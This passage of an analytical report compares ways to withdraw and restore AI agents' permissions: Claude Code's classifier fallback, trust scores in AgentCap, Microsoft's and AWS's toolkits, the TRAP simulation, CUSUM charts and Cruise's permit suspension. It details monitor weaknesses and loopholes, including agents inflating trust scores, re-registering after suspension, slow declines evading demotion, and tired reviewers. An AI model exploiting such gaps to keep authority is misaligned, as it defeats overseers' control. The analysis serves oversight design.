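| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The first column matters most for the fallback rule, because the human takes over just after the classifier has blocked actions. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 85%. Suppose that eighty of every hundred fallbacks come from missing context and twenty from an agent pursuing something dangerous. Users who behaved like the testers would let the harmless tasks continue, but would also approve seventeen of the twenty dangerous ones.

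Real users may do better than this after a fallback. The decline over a session suggests that people stop reading when prompts are frequent, and auto mode removes most of the routine ones. Users also reject some kinds of request more often than others, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. A prompt that appears after three blocks is unusual, and users might read it more carefully for that reason. The testers were answering ordinary prompts, so their results don't show whether users would.

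The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage anything of theirs. That probably made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester faced only one planted command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts wear people down, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

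Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

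A careful reviewer may still do as well as the classifier, or better. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A user who reads the prompt also knows whether they agreed to the action, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

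A fallback would make better use of this knowledge if the user had to confirm the specific danger. Claude Code already requires this when a user types an approval into the conversation. According to Anthropic, the message must name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch a command would overwrite, and it normally covers only that action. Approving a fallback prompt requires no such statement, yet it also restores auto mode for later actions, so a user can end this very short probation by clicking without reading.

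### After the session

Claude Code keeps both counts separately for each session. An agent that the classifier blocked nineteen times on Monday starts from zero in a new session on Tuesday, even if the model, instructions and task are the same. If a company runs forty sessions at once, the classifier could block 760 actions without any session reaching twenty.

This suits a problem that lasts only as long as the session, such as a misleading file the agent read, but not a tendency in the model's weights, which every session shares, or a bad line in the company's standing instructions. A company that wants a longer record has to build it. Anthropic provides a hook, a point where users can attach their own software, that captures each denied action. A company could use it to compare block rates between model versions, or to notice that the same kind of command is repeatedly blocked across many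 sessions.

After several blocks, Claude Code may offer to draft a list of trusted destinations from the project and from commands the agent ran in recent sessions. If the user accepts, those destinations stay trusted across sessions until somebody removes them, whereas the withdrawal of auto mode lasts only until the next approval or the end of the session.

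## Trust scores that fall with errors and recover with clean work

Claude Code discards its counts of blocked actions when a session ends. A trust score carries an agent's record from one session to the next. Software raises the score after clean work, lowers it after errors, and compares it with a threshold before letting the agent act. Companies and researchers have published several such schemes but almost no results from agents in actual use, so most conclusions about these rules come from working through their arithmetic.

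### The rule in AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools. Before each call, the agent requests a permit for one kind of action. The gate issues the permit only if the agent's trust *t*, a number between 0 and 1, is high enough and several other conditions hold. In the paper's sample banking policy, a permit to send money lasts thirty seconds, covers one call and requires trust of at least 0.8, which is also the trust an agent starts with by default.

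Two formulas update the score:

- after a clean outcome, *t* becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*)
- after an anomaly, *t* becomes 0.7*t*

A clean outcome closes 1% of the gap between the trust score and 1, while an anomaly cuts the score by 30%. An anomaly can be a completed call that the company's systems label as abnormal, or a request that the gate refused. When the score falls below a first threshold, AgentCap cancels the agent's permits for sensitive actions. Below 0.3, it cancels all the agent's permits and puts the agent in a sandbox, where the gate refuses every request.

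| Anomalies in a row, starting from 0.8 | Trust | What the agent loses | Clean outcomes needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | Sending money, under the sample policy | 79 |
| 2 | 0.392 | All write access | 111 |
| 3 | 0.274 | Everything | 129 |

The last column follows from the first formula. Each clean outcome multiplies the gap between the score and 1 by 0.99, so after one anomaly the agent needs *n* clean outcomes, where *n* is the smallest number for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.2.

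Under this rule, each further error adds fewer clean outcomes to the number an agent needs to recover. The first anomaly requires 79, the second adds 32 and the third adds 18. Even an agent whose trust had fallen to zero would need only 161 clean outcomes to return to 0.8, if it could still work. Wald's test, at the error rates assumed for the coding agent, required about 254 clean actions for each error.

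Because refusals count as anomalies, one setback can quickly lead to the sandbox. After a first anomaly, trust is 0.56 and the gate refuses to let the agent send money. If the agent asks again, that refusal lowers its trust to 0.392, and another attempt lowers it to 0.274. The original anomaly may have been an error in the policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the gate sometimes refuses legitimate calls, and on tasks with no attack, the completion rate of an agent running on GPT-5.4 was 7.2 percentage points lower with the gate in place. Claude Code also reacts to three blocks in a row, but by handing the decision to a human who can correct the mistake.

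### What the score detects

Over a long run, the score settles around an average that depends on the share *q* of outcomes that are anomalies:

average *t* = 0.01(1 − *q*) / (0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*)

At a trust score of 0.8, gains and losses balance when about 0.8% of outcomes are anomalies, and the score drifts down if the rate is higher. Suppose every error counts as an anomaly. The sound coding agent, which errs on 0.1% of its actions, would then average 0.97, and the unsound one, which errs on 1%, would average 0.77. Both averages are far above 0.3, a level the average falls to only when about 7% of outcomes are anomalies.

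An agent with a lower error rate reaches the sandbox only if its anomalies come close together. Two in a row lower its trust score from 0.8 to 0.392. If it then completes seven clean actions before the third anomaly, its score ends at 0.303 and it stays out of the sandbox. Wald's test, by contrast, demoted an agent for three errors within about 255 actions. AgentCap's rule therefore detects a sudden burst of anomalies well, such as when malicious text has taken over an agent, but is poor at detecting an agent that is only somewhat unreliable.

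Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the rule with 23 settings, changing one parameter at a time. The sandbox closed after one to ten anomalies, depending on the setting.

| Parameter | Values tested | Anomalies before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trust lost per anomaly | 0.1 to 0.7 | 10 down to 1 |
| Share of the gap closed per clean outcome | 0.005 to 0.05 | 3 throughout |
| Threshold for losing sensitive permits | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 throughout |
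| Threshold for losing everything | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting trust | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |

These counts come from applying the formula to consecutive anomalies, so the recovery rate made no difference. It matters in practice, because an agent would need 158 clean outcomes to recover from one anomaly at the slowest rate tested and 16 at the fastest. The threshold for sensitive permits matters too, because at 0.6 or 0.7 an agent would lose write access after its first anomaly instead of its second. Every setting approved the one legitimate request in its trial, but one request is little evidence of how often a sound agent would lose permissions over months of work.

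In a broader test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to misdirect the agent, AgentCap cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero. But besides the trust score, the gate checks where payment details came from and which permits an agent may hold together. None of the controlled scenarios isolated the trust score, so the improvement may be due to the other checks.

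### Microsoft: trust that fades with time

In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of programs for controlling AI agents. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* argues that simply dividing agents into trusted and untrusted does not suit systems that constantly change. The toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* divides trust scores into five tiers. An agent that drops below 500 can only read, and a human must review it within a day. Below 300, the toolkit suspends it until somebody investigates and registers it again. Clean work restores 10 points a day, no agent may gain more than 50 points in a day, and promotion requires at least seven days of observation. A detected anomaly can trigger quarantine, an immediate suspension that only a human can lift. Once released, the agent restarts at 300,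 so at 10 points a day it needs forty days to reach 700, the score that the guide's middle setting requires for deploying software.

A newly registered agent with a verified human sponsor starts at 600, so an agent suspended for repeated violations could register again and return with twice the score of one that left quarantine. The investigation is the only safeguard against this.

Inactivity also lowers the score. Posting as mosiddi (2026), a member of the Microsoft team explained in *Agent Governance Toolkit* that agents should have to keep demonstrating that they can be trusted. Microsoft's documents give different rates of decline. Under the guide, an idle agent loses nothing for a week and then 2 points a day, and an agent in the 700–899 tier cannot fall below 500 through inactivity. Under the technical specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, the score falls by default by 2 points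 an hour until it reaches 100. An agent at 700 that sat idle for just over eight days would lose its credentials under the specification but only about 2 points under the guide.

The case for fading is weak when a company runs its own agent, because the company usually knows when it has replaced the model, instructions or tools and can put the agent on probation then. Fading makes more sense for an agent that another organisation runs, since that organisation could change the agent without telling anyone.

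An error can also lower other agents' scores. In an example from Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, an agent loses 50 points for an unauthorised call, and an agent it works with loses 7.5. This is reasonable if the first agent may have passed bad data to the second. But copies with the same weights, which are the agents most likely to share a fault in the model, lose no points unless they have worked with the first agent.

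### AWS: a separate floor for safety

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score from 0 to 100 based on the agent's last fifty actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in testing.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
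|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

To move up, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier and stay there for a full window. It drops a tier as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its current one. An agent therefore enters the trusted tier at 76 and leaves it at 71, and this gap prevents it from switching back and forth at the boundary.

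The safety score also has its own minimum. Without this minimum, an agent with perfect marks elsewhere and zero for safety would still score 80 and remain trusted. The agent drops a tier immediately, whatever its total score, if its safety score falls below the minimum or the software detects planted instructions. If the safety score was the cause, the system also reinstalls the last version known to be stable.

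The system has to rely mainly on the floor to catch rare errors, because they lower the total only slightly. One wrong answer in fifty lowers accuracy by two points and the total by half a point. An agent that errs on 1% of its actions has a 61% chance of completing any given window without an error. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no results from using them.

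### The Digital Apprentice: one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* gives each of an agent's skills its own level of autonomy. At the lowest working level, the agent writes drafts in isolation and a human reviews all of them. At the next, its output can take effect once a human approves it, and at the highest it works alone under monitoring. Software demotes a skill when the correction rate exceeds a limit or when requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before. Using a rate prevents a single poor output from causing a demotion.

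Promotion always requires a human, including promotion back to a level the agent held before. The correction rate must also be low and lower than it was three windows earlier. Read literally, that last condition excludes the best agents, because an agent with no corrections from the start can't improve on zero, and a demoted agent would stop qualifying after three perfect windows. Requiring only that the rate had not risen would fix this.

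The design also distinguishes three causes of a fall in quality. The agent may have become worse, the human's methods may have changed, or somebody may have altered the scoring. Only the first leads to a rollback and more frequent review. The pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, tested whether a change of method could restore quality on unfamiliar topics, but it did not test demotion.

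### Earning back a permission that is gone

An agent that may no longer merge code cannot build up a record of good merges. In AgentCap's sandbox, the gate refuses every request, so the agent can never produce the 129 clean outcomes it needs, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no other way to leave. Under the default settings in Microsoft's specification, one demotion can lead to another. An agent whose score falls to 499 and who then gets no work would drop below 300 in about four days without making another error.

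The usual answer is trial work, in which the agent does the task but cannot put the result into effect. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent demoted to drafting still produces work that a human can correct and count. This is slow for merges, because an engineer would have to review 29 clean ones in a row to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, assuming the merges are independent.

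Simulation requires fewer resources but provides less evidence. The toolkit in Microsoft's tutorial has a shadow mode, in which software intercepts each action, checks it against policy and returns an invented result. This can show whether the agent still attempts forbidden actions, but not whether its code would have worked. Testing the code requires a realistic copy of the system, such as the staging environment where AWS tests every new version. A single unauthorised call in any hostile test case blocks the release, so AWS in effect applies a one-strike rule to unreleased versions.

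A company can then restore the permission in stages. The tutorial's example begins with an hour in shadow mode, continues with half an hour on 5% of real traffic, and ends with full service if a human approves. Each of the first two stages has a limit on the error rate. But time is a poor measure of probation, because an agent may handle very few tasks in the period. If an agent normally handles 200 tasks an hour, the middle stage covers only five tasks, and an agent that fails one task in ten has a 59% chance of completing all five. Requiring a minimum number of completed tasks would avoid this.

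Trial work is unnecessary if somebody has found and removed the cause of the errors. Microsoft's *Trust and Identity* includes a command that clears old warning signals after a repair so that the score can recover. The command would suit a case like the broken test server. A company should ask for evidence of the repair before using it, since it would also erase the record of an agent whose fault nobody had fixed.

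### Easy work and hard work in one score

A single score can hide a weak skill behind a strong one. Suppose 95% of the coding agent's actions are file reads that never go wrong and 5% are merges, of which it gets one in ten wrong. Only 0.5% of its actions are errors, so its trust under AgentCap's formula would average 0.87 and it could keep merging indefinitely.

Keeping a separate score for each skill, as *The Digital Apprentice* does, would expose the merges at once, but it leaves less evidence for each decision. A thousand actions spread over twenty skills average fifty per skill, too few to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. A company could use skill scores for ordinary mistakes and one shared trigger for ignored instructions, which are a concern in every kind of work.

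Easy work can also offset grave errors. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's sample policy, looking up a balance is a step towards sending money. If every completed lookup counts as a clean outcome, 79 of them would restore the right to send money after an anomaly, though they are almost no evidence that the next payment will be correct. If an agent made one disastrous error in every hundred actions, evenly spaced, its trust score would swing between about 0.60 and 0.85, and it would never lose its general write access. Under the defaults in Microsoft's specification, a critical event subtracts 100 points and each positive signal adds 5, so twenty routine successes cancel one critical event.

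An agent can inflate its trust score without intending to. If the software counts each call as an outcome, an agent that reads a file in ten pieces earns ten clean outcomes, while one that reads it all at once earns one. An agent that could see its score and choose its own steps could also inflate the score deliberately.

Some safeguards only slow this down. Under Microsoft's limit of 50 points a day, the twenty successes would take at least two days to have their full effect, but weeks of easy work would still restore the score. The limit also delays recovery for an agent that has really improved. AWS's safety floor is stronger, because speed and accuracy elsewhere cannot raise a low safety score.

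The sequential test suggests a more basic remedy, which is to weight each clean result by how much less likely an unreliable agent would have been to produce it. Reliable and unreliable agents are about equally likely to read a file successfully, so that should not count towards permission to merge. Merges also vary, and an agent could accumulate clean results from one-line changes. Deliberately assigning some of the probation tasks, including the kind that went wrong before, would prevent that.

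### A typo and a deletion

AgentCap multiplies trust by 0.7 after any anomaly, so a refused request that skipped a preliminary step lowers trust as much as a completed deletion. The gate stops a refused request before it does harm, but an agent that keeps making such requests may be looking for a gap in the policy, which is partly why Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count refusals. However, an agent that merely calls tools in the wrong order produces the same refusals, and its score falls just as much.

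Weights alone don't solve the problem. Under Microsoft's guide, an agent could lose more points for failing at a permitted task than for doing a forbidden one. A policy violation removes 50 points from the compliance part of the score, and a failed task removes 100 from the success part. After weighting, the violation lowers the total score by 17.5 points and the failure lowers it by 25. Failures in production count three times, so a failed task there lowers the total by 75.

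In the toolkit's specification, an agent with a score of 900 falls to 800 after an error of the highest severity. That leaves it in the second-highest tier, and under the guide's middle setting it can still deploy software. Weighting such errors heavily enough to prevent this would make the score work much like a one-strike rule for critical errors, which Microsoft's quarantine and AWS's safety floor already provide.

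The guide requires a human to lift a quarantine, but Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, by default releases an agent automatically after fifteen minutes and resets its counts of consecutive failures and refusals. A short pause is reasonable after twenty failed calls to a service that was temporarily down. The same default applies after ten attempts to exceed the agent's permissions, even though waiting does nothing to fix that problem.

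### When reviewers stop looking

The correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. If an agent botches 10% of its merges and a tired engineer notices 30% of those, the recorded rate is 3%. With a demotion limit of 5%, the agent would keep its permission.

Reviewer fatigue can even make an agent appear to improve. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If code reviewers' attention fell by the same proportion, the correction rate of an agent that never improved would drop by more than two-thirds. The agent would then satisfy the requirement in *The Digital Apprentice* that its rate be lower than it was three windows earlier. Requiring a person to authorise the promotion is a weak safeguard if that person relies on the same figures.

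*The Digital Apprentice* recommends periodically planting errors to check whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch six of twenty, their estimated detection rate is 30%, so an agent with a recorded error rate of 3% has an estimated true rate of 10% (3% divided by 0.3). Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, because the reviewers' real detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would put the agent's true error rate between about 6% and 25%. A company would need to plant many more errors, or treat a poor result as a reason to postpone the agent's promotion.

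AWS's safety score similarly depends on reviewers. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its score cannot exceed 70, but the cap disappears if they approve everything without reading it. AWS partly compensates by including a small share of invented tasks whose correct steps are known in the agent's work. Software compares the agent's tool calls with the expected sequence, so this part of the record stays accurate even when reviewers are inattentive.

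## Fast and slow demotion compared in a simulation

Most published schemes withdraw authority faster than they restore it, which their designers consider cautious. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) compared one such rule with four alternatives on the same simulated records. The rule demoted an agent at once when the agent's condition suddenly worsened, but almost never when the same decline was gradual.

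### The TRAP rule

The rule is called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. At regular intervals, software combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. A company might let its coding agent edit code at level 1 and merge changes at level 3, for example, though the levels have no set permissions in the study.

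An agent starts at the level that its readiness supports. At each later reading, TRAP applies the first of these cases that fits:

- **Drop:** If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous reading, the agent falls at once to the level its new readiness supports, unless it is already at or below that level. Its count of good readings returns to zero.
- **Rise:** If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the count goes up by one. At three in a row, the agent rises one level and the count starts again.
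- **Hold:** Otherwise the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

An agent at level 2, which covers scores from 0.35 to 0.50, therefore needs three consecutive readings of at least 0.55 to reach level 3. Promotion to level 5 is impossible because it would take readings of 0.85, and perfect trust and stability with no risk give only 0.80. Shihab and colleagues took the weights and thresholds from earlier work and did not calibrate them against real agents.

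### The rival policies and the traces

The static policy keeps each agent at its starting level. The symmetric policy requires three consecutive readings and a margin of 0.05 to move an agent one level up or down. The trust-only and risk-only policies apply TRAP's rule to a single signal instead of the combined score.

Shihab and colleagues ran all five policies on the same 100 traces, so different inputs cannot explain differences in the results. Each trace lasts 100 intervals. For the first 40, trust and stability vary slightly and risk stays low. At interval 40, trust drops by 0.20 to 0.40, stability drops by 0.10 to 0.25, and risk jumps from around 0.2 to around 0.7. Together these changes lower readiness by about 0.31 on average, or roughly two levels. Recovery begins at interval 60, when risk falls partway back and trust and stability start to rise.

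A random number generator produced the signals in the simulation, and no AI agent took part. All 100 traces came from one random stream with one set of assumptions. The study's confidence intervals cover chance differences between such traces, but not the effects of other kinds of noise or decline.

### When the decline is sudden

TRAP demoted the agent in the same interval that its condition worsened on all 100 traces. The symmetric policy took two intervals longer because it required a third bad reading.

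The study also measured excess authority, the number of the twenty degraded intervals in which an agent's level was higher than its current readiness supported. TRAP averaged 0.81 intervals and the symmetric policy averaged 9.79. This measure treats the readiness score as correct, so it measures how closely authority followed the score, not how much harm an agent would have done.

Authority also began to rise again sooner under TRAP, 10.72 intervals after recovery began compared with 17.14 under the symmetric policy. Both policies have the same requirements for promotion, so the likely explanation is that TRAP had demoted some agents further. For example, if readiness falls from 0.54 to 0.32, TRAP moves the agent from level 3 straight to level 1. The symmetric policy moves it only to level 2, because a further demotion would require readings below 0.30. The agent under TRAP then needs readings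 of 0.40 for its next promotion, while the agent under the symmetric policy needs 0.55.

The results fit this account. Of the 99 traces on which both policies promoted the agent again, TRAP did so earlier on 34, by an average of about 19 intervals, and at the same time as the symmetric policy on the other 65. Readiness recovers by about 0.007 per interval in the simulation, so gaining the extra 0.15 would take about 21 intervals. In such cases, TRAP's faster recovery only returns the agent to a level it would have kept under the symmetric policy.

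TRAP also granted more of its promotions during recovery while trust was still below 0.60 (55.5% compared with 48.0%), although 0.60 was simply the cut-off Shihab and colleagues chose. The risk-only policy did worse in another way, granting 24% of its promotions during the decline itself. The generator drew a new risk value at every interval, so a few low values in a row looked like an improvement.

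### When the decline is gradual

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over five, ten or twenty intervals. They added this test after seeing the main results, but wrote down the method and their predictions before running it. The table shows the average number of intervals of excess authority, out of twenty.

| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
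| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP lowered the agent's level on four of the 100 traces when the decline took five intervals, and on none when it took longer. With the two slower declines, it did slightly worse than a policy that never changes the level, because it had promoted a few agents shortly before their condition worsened. Its excess authority is smaller in the last row only because readiness takes longer to fall below the agent's level. The table omits the trust-only and risk-only policies because their single signals are usually higher than the combined score, which inflates their excess authority even when nothing is wrong.

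An example shows how TRAP misses the decline. An agent at level 3 starts with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20, which gives a readiness of 0.535. Over five intervals, trust falls to 0.40 and stability to 0.60, while risk rises to 0.75. Readiness drops by 0.061 each interval until it reaches 0.230, and then stays there.

| Interval | Readiness | Level it supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric policy |
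|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.230 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.230 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.230 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No single fall exceeds 0.10, so the drop case never applies. Readiness is also too low for a promotion, so only the hold case applies and the agent stays at level 3 indefinitely. If the whole fall had come in one interval, TRAP would have moved the agent to level 1 immediately. The symmetric policy compares readiness with fixed boundaries, so it demotes the agent after three readings below 0.45 and again after three below 0.30.

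TRAP demotes an agent based on how fast its readiness falls, not how low it is. Readiness could go from 0.80 to zero in ten equal steps without the agent losing any authority. The result also depends on how often the company measures readiness. A fall of 0.30 over one day triggers a demotion if software computes readiness daily, but with hourly computation the same fall becomes twenty-four steps of 0.0125 and triggers nothing. More frequent monitoring would therefore make this rule less protective.

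Lowering the threshold would help only with fairly quick declines. When the decline takes twenty intervals, readiness falls by about 0.015 per interval on average, but with random variation the largest single fall was 0.075. A threshold low enough to catch the average fall would also demote sound agents because of random variation.

Which result matters more depends on how real agents fail. A planted instruction or a faulty model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour suddenly, while a code base that slowly outgrows the agent's instructions would make it decline gradually. The simulation covers only straight-line declines of one size, so it does not show how TRAP would handle an agent that gets worse in stages or fails repeatedly.

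### The same condition at different levels

Because TRAP keeps an agent at its current level unless something triggers a change, two agents in the same condition can hold different authority. In one example, both agents have trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16, which gives a readiness of 0.536, but one is at level 0 and the other at level 3. Shihab and colleagues take this result from their earlier study of the rule, which tested fifty such conditions and produced a gap of three levels in every one. They constructed the agents' histories deliberately, so the results show that such gaps can occur, but not how often. In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the conditions that recurred appeared at more than one level, partly because an agent tends to stay at its level throughout a run.

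If both agents' readiness stayed the same, the published rule would narrow this gap to one level. The lower agent's readiness of 0.536 exceeds the 0.25 needed for promotion from level 0 and the 0.40 needed from level 1, so it would reach level 2 within six readings. It would stay there because the next promotion requires 0.55.

Agents' records are useful because they allow agents with different pasts to be treated differently. If one agent has just recovered from a serious decline and another has been steady for months, equal scores today don't justify equal expectations for next week. Wald's test also separates such agents, because it carries old errors forward. Different treatment is justified if the past helps to predict an agent's behaviour, and the difference should shrink as new evidence arrives.

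TRAP only partly meets this standard. Keeping a recovering agent low for a few readings is reasonable, but the last one-level gap never closes, however long the agent performs steadily. A newly registered agent with the same readiness would start at level 3, which leaves the same loophole as in Microsoft's toolkit.

The fault is more serious for an agent that has declined. An agent could earn level 4 with readings of 0.70, then decline slowly to 0.536 and still keep level 4, although its readiness now supports only level 3. The decline is evidence against the agent, but the rule takes into account only the authority it earned earlier. Trust scores usually include past conduct too, so a company that combined one with TRAP might count the same history twice.

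### Adding a trigger for low readiness

Shihab and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a rule with two triggers: a sharp drop, and readiness that is too low for the agent's level. If the second trigger worked like the symmetric policy's, the combined rule would presumably respond to sudden declines immediately but still allow about ten intervals of excess authority during gradual ones. Part of that excess comes from the margin, because an agent that stays just below a boundary never produces the three clearly bad readings required for demotion.

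Factories have faced the same problem for decades. The simplest monitoring method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from normal. The chart would eventually detect a slow decline because it compares each measurement with a fixed normal value, whereas TRAP compares it only with the previous measurement. But the chart can take a long time to detect a small change.

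A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls until they amount to an alarm. It is the general form of Page's version of Wald's test. For readiness, the total *C* after each reading would be

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + normal readiness − current readiness − *K*)

The allowance *K* keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) sets it at half the smallest change that the chart should detect quickly, so *K* is 0.05 if that change is 0.10. In the example above, the total reaches 0.011, 0.083 and then 0.216, so a chart with an alarm threshold of 0.20 raises an alarm at the third interval. It would take one interval if the entire fall came at once, and eight if the fall were spread over twenty.

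A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of measurements each chart takes to detect a lasting change. The first row gives the average number of measurements before a false alarm, so a higher number there is better.

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
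| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small changes about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms, but the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large changes. Factories therefore often use both. In 1982, Lucas described a scheme that uses CUSUM for small changes and Shewhart limits for large ones, which closely resembles the remedy Shihab and colleagues propose. A company could keep TRAP's immediate response to a sharp drop and use CUSUM as the second trigger.

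The chart can also be made stricter after a restart by setting the total to half the alarm level instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. The textbook credits this method to Lucas and Crosier. It cuts the time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, but shortens the average wait for a false alarm only from 465 to 430. For the coding agent judged by its errors, half the alarm level is 2.30, almost exactly the weight of one error. An agent that had just regained its permission to merge would therefore lose it again after two errors within about 255 actions, instead of the usual three. This is in effect a probation that ends by itself as error-free work brings the total down.

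*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay among all rules with the same average wait for a false alarm. That guarantee requires knowing how the measurements are distributed both before and after the change, which a company rarely knows about an agent.

Normal behaviour can be hard to define. In the simulation by Shihab and colleagues, a healthy agent's readiness wanders by about 0.05 over the first forty intervals. That is enough for a chart with a fixed baseline to accumulate shortfalls when nothing is wrong. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. Updating the baseline regularly would reduce false alarms, but if it followed the agent too closely, it would fall along with a slow decline and hide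 it.

Researchers have begun to use these charts on language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) sets its alarms using only healthy runs, which suits a company with few recorded failures. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses Page's method to decide when an agent should stop reusing a remembered solution.

A chart tuned for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, using 18 conversations with declining performance for each. The rules caught six of the 18 declines in Llama-3 70B and one of the 18 in Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns. A company that upgrades its agent's model would have to recalibrate the chart before relying on it to withdraw permissions.

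## Driverless car permits: Cruise and Waymo

California has withdrawn permissions from two robotaxi fleets that were already carrying passengers, so these cases provide evidence from working systems instead of simulated ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (service to the public). A company moves up through these permits much as the coding agent moves from editing to merging to deploying.

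### Half the fleet

In August 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 10 p.m. on 17 August, an emergency vehicle answering a call hit one that had entered an intersection on a green light, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as "non-severe" (Tech Brew, 2023).

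The DMV responded by halving Cruise's fleet to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the investigation was over and Cruise had taken corrective action. Hull (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called this an order, but the DMV's own statement, quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*, calls it a request. Cruise had good reason to agree, as it did, because the DMV can suspend its permits.

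This was a proportional step. Halving the number of cars roughly halves their encounters with fire engines, but it does not change how each remaining car handles them. The cut also applied equally to day and night, although the collision happened late in the evening. But the DMV did not yet know what had gone wrong, and running fewer cars reduces the harm from any fault, even an unidentified one.

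### The suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car start to pull over, according to Fortune's (2024) reconstruction. The car dragged her about 20 feet.

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds.

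| Permit | Provision | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | §228.20(b)(6) | The cars' performance shows that they are not safe for the public's operation |
| Deployment | §228.20(b)(3) | The manufacturer misrepresented information about the safety of its technology |
| Driverless testing | §227.42(b)(5) | An act or omission by the manufacturer makes its testing an unreasonable risk |
| Driverless testing | §227.42(c) | The safety of people on the road requires immediate suspension |

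The suspension had no set length. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement and would decide whether the company had completed them. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension was a severe demotion rather than a full revocation.

Only the second ground is explicitly about candour, and it applies only to deployment. But "act or omission" in the third is broad enough to cover a failure to disclose.

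### What Cruise told the regulators

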